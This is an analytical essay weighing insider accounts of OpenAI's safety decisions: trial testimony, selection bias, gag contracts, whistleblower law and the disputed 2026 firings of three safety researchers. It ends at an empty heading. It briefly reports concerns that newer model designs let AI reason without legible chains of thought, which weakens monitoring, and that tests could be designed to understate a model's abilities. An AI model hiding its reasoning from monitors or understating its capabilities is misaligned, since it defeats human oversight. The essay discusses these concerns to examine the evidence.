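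Earlier witnesses left open whether OpenAI needed the work of the teams it closed. Campbell testified that she thought the company would struggle to achieve its mission without that work. Someone who believes, as Robinson does, that safety research was short of ideas rather than resources could see the closures as a sensible reorganisation. That defence applies less well to Brundage's team, which did policy and preparation work as well as technical research. No reported testimony covers what the people who closed the teams said to one another about their reasons.

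The two former directors testified more about trust than policy. McCauley said the nonprofit structure was meant to resist investor pressure but worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Toner said there had been "no one single cause" for firing Altman, and described a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. The safety board episodes probably contributed to the firing, but it would be wrong to present either as the reason.

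Shivon Zilis, another former director, said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her account needs corroboration from board minutes or an email. Minutes would also show whether the directors were concerned about safety or about learning of a major launch late.

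Altman took the stand on 12 May and rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). A different version of the conversation with Murati would have been more useful than this defence of his character, but neither that article nor Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports him giving one.

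Altman testified that OpenAI changed its structure because becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful. On this account, commercial success serves the mission, so evidence that OpenAI wanted money fits both his explanation and Musk's. Evidence of how OpenAI chose between more money and more safety would distinguish them, but Musk's lawyers mostly attacked Altman's credibility and his investments in companies that do business with OpenAI.

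Sutskever confirmed the day before that he had written a memo in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. He also said he had later signed the letter calling for Altman's return, to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His change of mind does not mean he had come to doubt the memo. But he wrote the memo to persuade a board, so the messages he attached are better evidence than his commentary on them.

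### A case about a charity

Musk's lawyers picked witnesses who would help him, so they had no reason to call an employee who thought the safety reviews worked well. He also had a business reason to want OpenAI weakened. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he presented himself as an advocate for AI safety, while OpenAI argued that he had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to control it. OpenAI could call its own witnesses, but the claim against it was about a charity, so it had little reason to show the jury how its safety reviews usually went.

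The legal question also shaped what the lawyers asked. The judge and jury had to decide whether Musk's dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, and whether the two had broken it and enriched themselves. Nobody had to prove why OpenAI shortened its tests or rewrote the Preparedness Framework. The witnesses who described OpenAI's safety problems could not have shown why it revised the framework in April 2025, because Toner and McCauley had left the board in November 2023 and Murati and Campbell had left the company in 2024.

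On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). A year earlier she had declined to dismiss the fraud claim as late, because the record did not yet settle whether it was.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises or whose account of the safety board was true. According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the cut-off dates for the three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022. The safety board episodes seem to have happened later, so the jury could reach its verdict without deciding whether to believe what Murati or Campbell said about them.

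*Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal. News in July of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, concerned a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. International Business Times Australia did not report that Musk had filed an appeal in his own suit. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence. If Musk won the appeal, the courts would return to the question of the charity, and the safety evidence would still be secondary.

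### Breaking a rule and changing one

Both safety board episodes concern a breach of procedure, or an attempted one, rather than a policy change, in which people with authority replace the rule. Altman's reported claim that lawyers had exempted a model makes sense only if the rule otherwise applied, and Murati could enforce the rule because nobody had changed it.

Both episodes also predate the policy changes that critics most often cite. The India test took place in 2022, and Altman made his claim about the lawyers before the board fired him in November 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework the following month, so neither episode could have violated that policy, and neither explains why OpenAI revised it in April 2025.

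A breach can still be relevant to a later change. People may have kept breaking a rule because they found it unworkable, which would support the learning explanation, or because it got in the way of launches, which would support commercial pressure. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to know what the people who rewrote the rule said about the earlier breaches, and whether the new text fixed the problem or only permitted the old conduct. For the April 2025 framework, the drafters, including Robinson, could say whether anyone raised the India test or the disputed exemption while they were writing it.

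## Who speaks publicly and who is kept from speaking

The people who drafted OpenAI's April 2025 framework could describe what they discussed, but most public accounts come from other people. Some insiders choose not to speak, and others are not allowed to. These two kinds of silence bias the public record in different ways, as a calculation with invented numbers can show.

### A worked example of missing testimony

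Suppose a company with 1,000 employees loosens a safety rule. Of these, 200 think commercial pressure was the reason, and the other 800 think the old rule had not worked. Unhappy people have more reason to talk to a journalist, so 10% of the 200 speak publicly (20 people), but only 0.5% of the 800 do (4 people). Among those who speak, 83% blame commercial pressure, compared with 20% of the whole staff. This is selection bias, which occurs when the people who speak differ from those who do not.

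Now suppose the company's contracts silence three quarters of the critics who would have spoken. Five critics remain alongside the same four defenders, and the critics' share falls to 5 of 9, or 56%. This figure is closer to the truth, but only because the contracts happen to offset the exaggeration caused by selection, and the public has lost 15 witnesses who might have described something useful. The five who still talk are probably the ones most willing to risk a lawsuit, so they may be angrier or richer than the critics who stay silent.

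The general rule looks like the one for likelihood ratios:

$$\text{odds among speakers} = \text{odds among staff} \times \frac{\text{share of critics who speak}}{\text{share of defenders who speak}}$$

There is one critic for every four other employees. Critics are 20 times as likely to speak publicly, so five critics speak for every other employee who does. With the contracts, critics are only 5 times as likely to speak, which leaves five critics for every four other speakers. To make the share of critics the same among speakers as among staff, the contracts would have to silence 95% of the critics who would otherwise speak.

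Someone who sees 20 critics and 4 defenders speak publicly can estimate what share of the staff agrees with the critics only by guessing how much more likely critics are to speak. If critics are 5 times as likely to speak as defenders, half the staff agree with them. If they are 50 times as likely, about 9% do. Even the true percentage would measure only staff opinion, and most of the 1,000 employees never saw the decision being made.

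Neither distortion weakens a document as evidence. If one critic leaks an email in which the chief executive ties the new rule to a launch date, the email is as informative as it would be if 500 people had leaked it. But selection affects which emails get out, so a leaked email is much better evidence of what its author wrote than of how often people at the company wrote such things.

### The interests of people who leave and people who stay

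People who leave often take jobs that give them a reason to criticise their old employer. Jan Leike and Todor Markov went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Mira Murati founded a competitor. Daniel Kokotajlo runs a group that forecasts the future of AI, and alarming news probably brings it readers.

Companies point to these interests when they reply to critics. In April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who mentioned Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The letter's organisers answered that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed it worked at Anthropic. Markov, a former OpenAI employee, did work there, but he had signed the amicus brief in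 Musk's lawsuit earlier that month, not this letter.

Adding up signatures can overstate the number of people involved. Twelve former employees signed the brief and nine signed the letter, but five signed both, so the 21 signatures came from 16 people.

Former employees also have financial and career reasons to stay silent. Many still own shares in the company, and in a small industry the next employer may ask the last one for a reference. But critics get more encouragement to go public than satisfied employees, whom few people outside a company's press office urge to speak. In a cross-posted episode of his podcast, Wiblin asks Anthropic staff to speak up against a draft bill the company had circulated, and says staff should object loudly and sometimes quit and speak out.

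Those who stay usually have equity, friends at work and a belief in what they are doing. Over time, fewer of the strongest critics remain among them. If 60 of the 200 critics in the example resign, the critics' share of the staff falls from 20% to 15% without anyone changing their mind. If the chief executive then said that nearly everyone at the company supports the policy, that would be true, but partly because opponents had left.

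Staff may also stay quiet in public because they get results in private. Wiblin thinks companies take objections seriously because they fear losing staff who come to see them as "the bad guys". If he is right, an employee who wants to change a policy may do better by arguing inside the company than by giving an interview, and outsiders would hear least about the objections that worked.

### What open letters add

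Open letters can reduce selection bias because they include people who would never give an interview. But signing is riskier for employees when their employer does not approve of the letter.

| Letter | Who signed | What they wanted | Employer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman | More than 700 of about 770 OpenAI employees | The board's resignation and Altman's return | Most senior managers supported it |
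| June 2024, "right to warn" | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Freedom to raise concerns about risks | The letter criticised company contracts |
| April 2025, to two attorneys general | More than 30 people, nine of them former OpenAI staff | Intervention in OpenAI's restructuring | OpenAI defended its plan |
| 2026, on military uses of AI | Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees | Resistance to pressure from the US military | Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon |
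| July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier" | 1,134 staff of AI developers at launch | Tools to slow AI development if necessary | Anthropic's chief executive signed, and OpenAI endorsed the aim |

The 2023 letter had the highest participation rate but may be the least informative about what people thought. Ilya Sutskever signed it days after helping to remove Altman, and he testified that he signed to save the company. Murati signed too, although she had supplied some of the evidence against Altman. A pending sale of employees' shares also depended on the company surviving. So staff had several reasons to sign that did not involve trusting Altman on safety, and anyone who refused would have stood out.

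The signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, which has more to do with safety policy, asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. All 1,134 of the original signers worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included staff of OpenAI, Google, Meta, and smaller firms such as Murati's Thinking Machines. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number had passed 1,200 by the next day.

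The letter's request is consistent with rival pressure, because people who think it pointless to slow down alone would want a way to slow down together. But it is weak evidence that rival pressure moved any particular company, since a leader who mainly wanted revenue could also sign while nobody had to slow down yet. OpenAI's own statement, reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, places the need "at some point in the future". The letter is better evidence that many more employees worry about the speed of development than the few who resign over it. Judging how many more would require knowing how many employees the organisers approached and how many declined.

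Each signature on the military letter carries more weight because the signers opposed something their employers might want to do. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees publicly objected, so staff at these companies do sometimes oppose a commercially attractive decision as a group. They have not produced a letter of that size about shortened testing, perhaps because many more of them knew about the military contracts than about any testing schedule.

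### What contracts forbid

Nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements restrict different kinds of testimony, though people often call both "NDAs." A tester bound only by a nondisclosure agreement may call the company reckless but may not reveal that an executive cut a confidential test from ten days to three. One bound only by a non-disparagement agreement may not criticize the company but may repeat public facts, such as a published testing date. A tester bound by both can say very little about the company except praise.

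A vague accusation such as "Safety came second" could come from someone who saw nothing or from a well-placed witness whose lawyer removed the details. Under the five premises for using testimony, both statements would count as opinion, and outsiders cannot tell them apart.

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A competitor could copy a model's design from a careless remark, and Anthropic excludes model designs from what its staff should share with METR, even though it is giving METR's evaluators access much like an employee's. Executives may also argue more frankly about a policy if they don't expect their words to be published. But a confidentiality clause that covers everything an employee learned at work also bars them from disclosing why a policy changed.

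OpenAI's exit agreements required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The contracts also forbade them to mention the promise, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or was bound to silence. Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. After Vox published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

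That exception may be important because senior people are the most likely to negotiate a mutual promise when they leave and the most likely to have been present when a policy changed. OpenAI's release could therefore have freed many former researchers to speak while leaving some of those who best know why policies changed still bound by their agreements.

Altman initially denied knowing about the equity terms. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that documents with his signature later came to light, which is why Markov accuses him of lying. The signature is good evidence that Altman approved the documents but weaker evidence that he had read the relevant clause, since chief executives sign many documents. The terms themselves are no longer in dispute.

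In June 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 people signed the "right to warn" letter. They argued that as long as governments did not oversee the companies effectively, hardly anyone except insiders could hold them to account, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism over risks, to create a way to anonymously reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all the signers who still worked at OpenAI. In 2026, hundreds of current staff signed the letter on pacing under their own names. The main difference was probably that signing had become less risky, because their bosses were signing too.

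Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that the company was silencing staff through restrictive nondisclosure agreements, according to the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group. An SEC rule bars companies from imposing agreements that restrict reporting to the agency, even if no one is actually silenced. Sayidali and colleagues write that one case under this rule led to an $18 million penalty. The complaint about OpenAI remains an allegation. The rule covers only reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law, so it would not free someone to tell a journalist why a testing schedule changed.

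Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had been removing them since June, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. This was milder than OpenAI's practice because severance is extra money, while the OpenAI staff stood to lose shares they already owned. But Anthropic disclosed the terms only after outsiders had raised the subject. Until then, readers could not have known that some of the former employees who stayed silent had agreed not to criticize the company. Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy bans such terms, which makes later silence a little more informative.

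Withdrawing a clause does not remove its effect at once. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. It found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Dismissals can have a similar effect. Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Colleagues who cannot tell which account is true may still decide to keep quiet. They may also have been discouraged that autumn, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The researchers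 dispute the charge in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

### Companies that produce few accounts

OpenAI has produced far more insider accounts than Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, but the number of accounts is a poor way to rank the companies' safety practices. Musk's lawsuit forced testimony out of OpenAI, and nobody has brought a comparable case against the others. OpenAI also recruited people by promising unusual restraint. The Decoder reports that some of the former employees behind the amicus brief say colleagues turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they trusted OpenAI's nonprofit control. People who joined for that reason could feel betrayed if OpenAI broke its promise, whereas a company that never made one could behave worse and disappoint fewer of its staff.

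How much silence is worth depends on how easily people could have broken it. Suppose 20 employees of a company know that leaders cut a safety test for commercial reasons, and that each would speak publicly with probability 0.05. The probability that all 20 stay quiet is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If leaders had done nothing of the kind, silence would be practically certain, so it is about 1 / 0.36 = 2.8 times as likely at an innocent company than at a guilty one. That is evidence in the company's favour. If strict contracts reduce each person's probability of speaking to 0.01, the chance that nobody speaks rises to 0.82 and the ratio falls to 1.2. On these numbers, silence at a company with strict contracts is almost no evidence of innocence.

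The calculation also assumes that the 20 people decide independently. In practice, people watch what happens to the first colleague who speaks, and a bad outcome for one can silence the others, so silence is even weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. A long silence should be somewhat reassuring, however, at a large company with hundreds of witnesses and no restrictive contracts.

### What the law protects

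Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain facts to certain recipients. None of the main ones protects someone merely for disclosing why a company made a decision.

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law itself | Contractors, most other staff, and disclosures to the press |
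| EU Whistleblower Directive (2019), which the AI Act extends to its own rules | Employees, former employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law | Decisions that are unwise but legal |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and dangers that a company fails to address | Breaches of state law, staff of outside evaluators, and disclosures to the press |

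The protection is narrow. Suppose a tester hears an executive say that testing must stop on Friday because of a launch. The company later tells the public that it shortened the test because of automation. The tester thinks this explanation is false and wants to say so.

In California the tester would first have to count as a "covered employee", which means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A tester probably would, but the assistant who took the minutes of the meeting probably would not, and neither would a researcher like Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training. The bill lost its protection for contractors on its way through the Legislature, so an outside tester would not qualify.

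For SB 53 to protect the tester, the report would then have to describe a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) reproduces the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Stopping a test early rarely creates a danger that clear. An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in might also have struggled to show that the likely damage was that large.

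The other route is to report a breach of SB 53. Under that law, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. An invented justification might break the second rule, though the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Courts would have to decide whether giving a true but secondary reason is misleading. The duty to publish a justification applies only to the frameworks that companies publish to comply with the law, not to their separate voluntary policies.

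SB 53 improves internal reporting channels. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes an anonymous reporting process with monthly updates for the reporting employee and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. According to the bill's official digest, published by CalMatters, a successful plaintiff could also recover legal fees. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) faults the law's protections overall but credits it with giving employees a secure channel and reminding them of their rights.

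These channels could matter for later inquiries into motive. A quarterly summary is a dated record that directors had heard about a complaint, which would make it much harder for them to say afterwards that nobody had objected to the shorter tests. But the public may never see the summary. Employees' reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish only an anonymised, aggregated account of them each year.

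European law protects more people and, in some circumstances, disclosures to the press. Someone may go public if regulators fail to act on a report, or if they have good reason to think the public faces imminent danger. Under the directive's preamble, a whistleblower's motives are also irrelevant to whether they deserve protection. An angry former employee, or one who works for a competitor, qualifies on the same terms as anyone else, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. But the hypothetical tester would still need to show a breach of EU law, and a company may legally shorten a voluntary test for commercial reasons. Most of the decisions in question are also made in California, where the directive may do little to help staff.

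The American bill would come closest to protecting the tester, because it would allow a report to any member of Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its labour committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. He and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and will expire with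 the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), so a new version would depend on their priorities.

Even if the bill became law, it might not protect the tester. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill protects a report of danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. They argue that an employer could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, to claim that this condition was not met. The employee would also have to prove that the danger was "substantial and specific", which is difficult for someone who knows only that a test ended early.

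Gitau and colleagues worry most about people who see a great deal of a developer's work but are not its employees. An evaluator at an outside organisation could learn that a company had reported its results selectively or designed a test to understate a model's abilities. The bill might not protect the evaluator against the developer, because the evaluator works for a different organisation. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone to whom a developer has given access under a written agreement. Sayidali and colleagues add that developers can cut off outside researchers who find something inconvenient.

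Both groups also want the law to state that taking away equity counts as retaliation. The bill provides for reinstatement and double back pay, which might not compensate someone like Kokotajlo, whose shares mattered far more than his salary. They also favour a version of the SEC's rule, because the bill makes a nondisclosure agreement unenforceable only once an employee has spoken. The prospect of winning in court several years later does little to reassure someone who is still deciding whether to speak. Most of these writers work for or with groups that campaign for whistleblowers, so they have reason to emphasise the gaps, but readers can check their interpretation against the text of the bill.

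### How often whistleblowers are right

Research on other industries gives some idea of how far to trust people who report wrongdoing. The compliance company NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for thousands of employers, has found in recent years that the typical organisation substantiates a little over 40% of the reports it investigates. Organisations substantiate named reports more often than anonymous ones. An unsubstantiated report may be false, but the investigator may also have lacked evidence, and the organisation under investigation usually pays the investigator.

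Legal outcomes are also a poor measure of whether insiders' accounts are accurate. Gitau and colleagues cite two senators who objected that the US Department of Labor had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal. The department dismissed many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company and so was not eligible to complain, whether or not the complaint was accurate.

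In a 2010 study, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined who had brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees accounted for about 17% of the cases, more than the SEC or the auditors. In about four fifths of the cases with a named employee, that person said the company had fired them, forced them out or changed their duties. Because the researchers had screened out cases that looked frivolous, their sample can't be used to estimate how often employees make false accusations. It does show that insiders notice things that professional monitors miss, and why many insiders would rather stay silent.

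There are too few AI cases to calculate what percentage of insider claims are accurate, and the cases that became famous may be the ones that checked out. Still, several specific claims have held up. An OpenAI representative confirmed the one-week test of GPT-4o, Microsoft eventually confirmed the early use of GPT-4 in India, and OpenAI withdrew the exit terms that former staff had described. These claims were about conduct, so someone could check them against a calendar, a server log or a contract. Hotline investigators and fraud researchers also deal mostly with such claims, so their figures are little help in judging how often insiders are right about why leaders made a decision.

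## The disputed firings of three OpenAI safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers say it punished them for raising concerns and working with outside safety groups. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the motive, but the two accounts overlap more than the public dispute suggests.

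### From a press report to a dismissal

All three researchers worried that people would lose the ability to check how AI models reason. A reasoning model writes out its working, called its chain of thought. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, that argued for preserving the chain of thought. Some newer designs could let a model reason for longer while writing down less, which might make it more capable but harder to monitor.

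Most of this account of what followed comes from a Wall Street Journal reconstruction that Hindustan Times republished. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with Greenblatt.

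Greenblatt was also helping METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

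On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and the company replied the next day.

### The two accounts, claim by claim

When an insider and a company contradict each other, it helps to split both accounts into separate claims. Some are undisputed. Of the others, some can be verified and some depend only on someone's word.

Three reports contain most of the material on the firings. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story, gives the reasons each researcher remembers hearing for their dismissal. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarises the letter, and ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's reply.

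| Claim | The researchers | OpenAI | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of them used Signal with disappearing messages | Korbak calls this basic good security | Signal was not approved, but was not the sole reason for the firings | Both sides accept it |
| Wang opened an executive's email | By mistake, through access that she had asked OpenAI to remove | It had no problem with the access as such | Both sides accept it; email logs would show how often |
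| OpenAI gave them no written explanation | All three say so | Its reply does not address this | The researchers' word |
| OpenAI had approved their outside contacts | Board members and top executives knew of them | They broke "clear policies" | Each side's word; the policy and any written approval would settle it |
| They shared confidential information | They deny it | They mishandled sensitive information | Each side's word |
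| There was a further breach of trust | The reasons they heard do not add up | There was, and it will not describe it | OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI fired them for their safety work | They believe so | It denies this | An inference against a denial |

Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email, but a spokeswoman told the Journal that the access was not the problem. Whoever spoke to Wang may have given her a reason that the company doesn't stand behind, or OpenAI may have objected to something she did afterwards. Wang says she showed the contents to nobody and reported the incident immediately.

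The researchers' letter also has a weakness. It says that they acted "within the working norms of the time", which does not mean that they followed the written rules. If OpenAI's policy forbade Signal and half the research staff used it anyway, the three could have broken a clear rule, as the company says, while still behaving like many of their colleagues.

Both sides' statements about the handling of information may also be literally true. Balesni wrote that he "never shared company IP", meaning intellectual property such as the design of a model. OpenAI alleged that the three violated its policies on handling sensitive information, which someone can do without revealing a secret, for instance by discussing permitted subjects on an unapproved app. In its reply of 9 October, the company did not accuse any of them of being The Information's source. Greenblatt, whom Balesni says investigators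 named as the suspected leaker, also denies it.

On 8 October, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had fired him over the way he communicated with METR and had given no details. He later told the Journal that the company's complaint was that he had "interacted with a third party through unsanctioned channels". The two accounts are consistent, but the later one is more specific and makes the objection sound narrower, as if it concerned the channel he used rather than the conversation itself.

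### The breach that OpenAI will not describe

In its reply, OpenAI said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". This is the company's strongest claim, but outsiders cannot examine it. OpenAI said it generally keeps individual employment matters private and thought a public back and forth would resolve nothing. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the company was no more specific.

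Readers therefore can't test the claim, and the researchers can't rebut it without denying every possible breach. The claim could still be true, since companies keep quiet about dismissals for ordinary reasons, such as the risk of a defamation suit. In this case, a full description of the breach might also reveal the information OpenAI was trying to protect.

The likelihood ratio gives a rough idea of how much the silence should count. If a company with a real breach to describe would stay vague with probability 0.7, and a company without one would do so with probability 0.9 because it has nothing to show, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.8. A reader who started at even odds would now put the chance of a real breach at 44%. These numbers are made up, but any plausible ones would give a similarly small shift.

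Privacy is a poorer explanation for why the researchers themselves have nothing in writing, because a letter to a former employee about his own conduct would not expose his private affairs to anyone. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three of them directly, and said he expected it would not. When the Journal's story appeared later that month, the three said they had still received no written explanation. The likeliest innocent reason is legal caution, because a letter would become evidence if any of them sued. A guilty company would be cautious for the same reason, so the missing letter doesn't help much to show whether OpenAI is innocent or guilty, even though Balesni predicted it.

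OpenAI has also relaxed its rule when it wanted to. In its reply, it named the three researchers, accused them of a serious breach, and answered the Journal's questions about Signal and Wang's email access. It could offer to publish the findings if all three consented. If any of them refused, that would count against their account, while OpenAI's refusal to make the offer would count slightly against the company.

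### What the researchers stand to gain

The three also have reasons to tell the story as they do. They presumably want to work in AI again, and a reputation for leaking could end a career in a field where employers guard their designs. They may have legal claims against OpenAI. They were already campaigning for outside evaluators and for models whose reasoning people can read, and their dismissal brought both causes far more attention than an internal proposal could have.

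The denials of leaking are weak evidence, because people accused of leaking would deny it whether or not they had done it. The three researchers' accounts of the meetings are better evidence because they were there, but their claims about OpenAI's motive are inferences. Korbak had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and wrote, "I believe that was why I was fired," in the post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni's claim that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests is also an inference. Neither man has described hearing a decision-maker give the reason he alleges.

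The disappearing messages weaken both sides' cases. A full record of the chats with Greenblatt might have cleared the researchers or proved the company right, but because the app deleted messages, the best evidence on the central charge may no longer exist. The researchers chose to have the messages disappear, perhaps for the ordinary security reasons that Korbak gives.

### Whether the stated reasons were a pretext

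A pretext is a reason someone gives to hide the real one, and it can be true. An employer who wants to get rid of a critic may look for a broken rule and find one, so proof that the three researchers broke a rule would not prove that OpenAI fired them for it.

Wiblin thinks the reasons were probably pretextual. By the researchers' accounts, OpenAI fired all three at the same hour but gave each a different, weak reason. The company then announced that there had been a bigger breach all along. His suspicion of this last step is reasonable, because a company that keeps adding reasons may have decided on the firings first.

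The differences between the reasons are less significant, because an investigation that searches several people's phones and accounts will often find different things on each. Companies also hold such meetings at the same time so that nobody can warn a colleague or copy files. It is unclear how a search for one leaker led OpenAI to fire three people it has not publicly accused of that leak.

A better test of whether OpenAI was punishing the three for their criticism would be to compare them with other staff, since the security team also questioned other people. The case for punishment would be much stronger if some of those people had used Signal in the same way, had never pressed the company on safety, and kept their jobs, and much weaker if similar breaches had also led OpenAI to fire people with no record of criticism. OpenAI's security team could make this comparison quickly. A lawsuit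 by any of the three might force the company to disclose it, unless the dispute went to private arbitration.

OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing the sensitive parts. He also said that a major reason for the firing was a memo he had sent to board members criticising the company's security. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

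Wang was referring to these or similar cases when she wrote that the three "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". Repeated cases are some evidence of a habit, but a company that punishes critics and a company that is strict about information would both fire several safety researchers over the years, because talking to outsiders is a large part of these researchers' work.

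### What the three predicted

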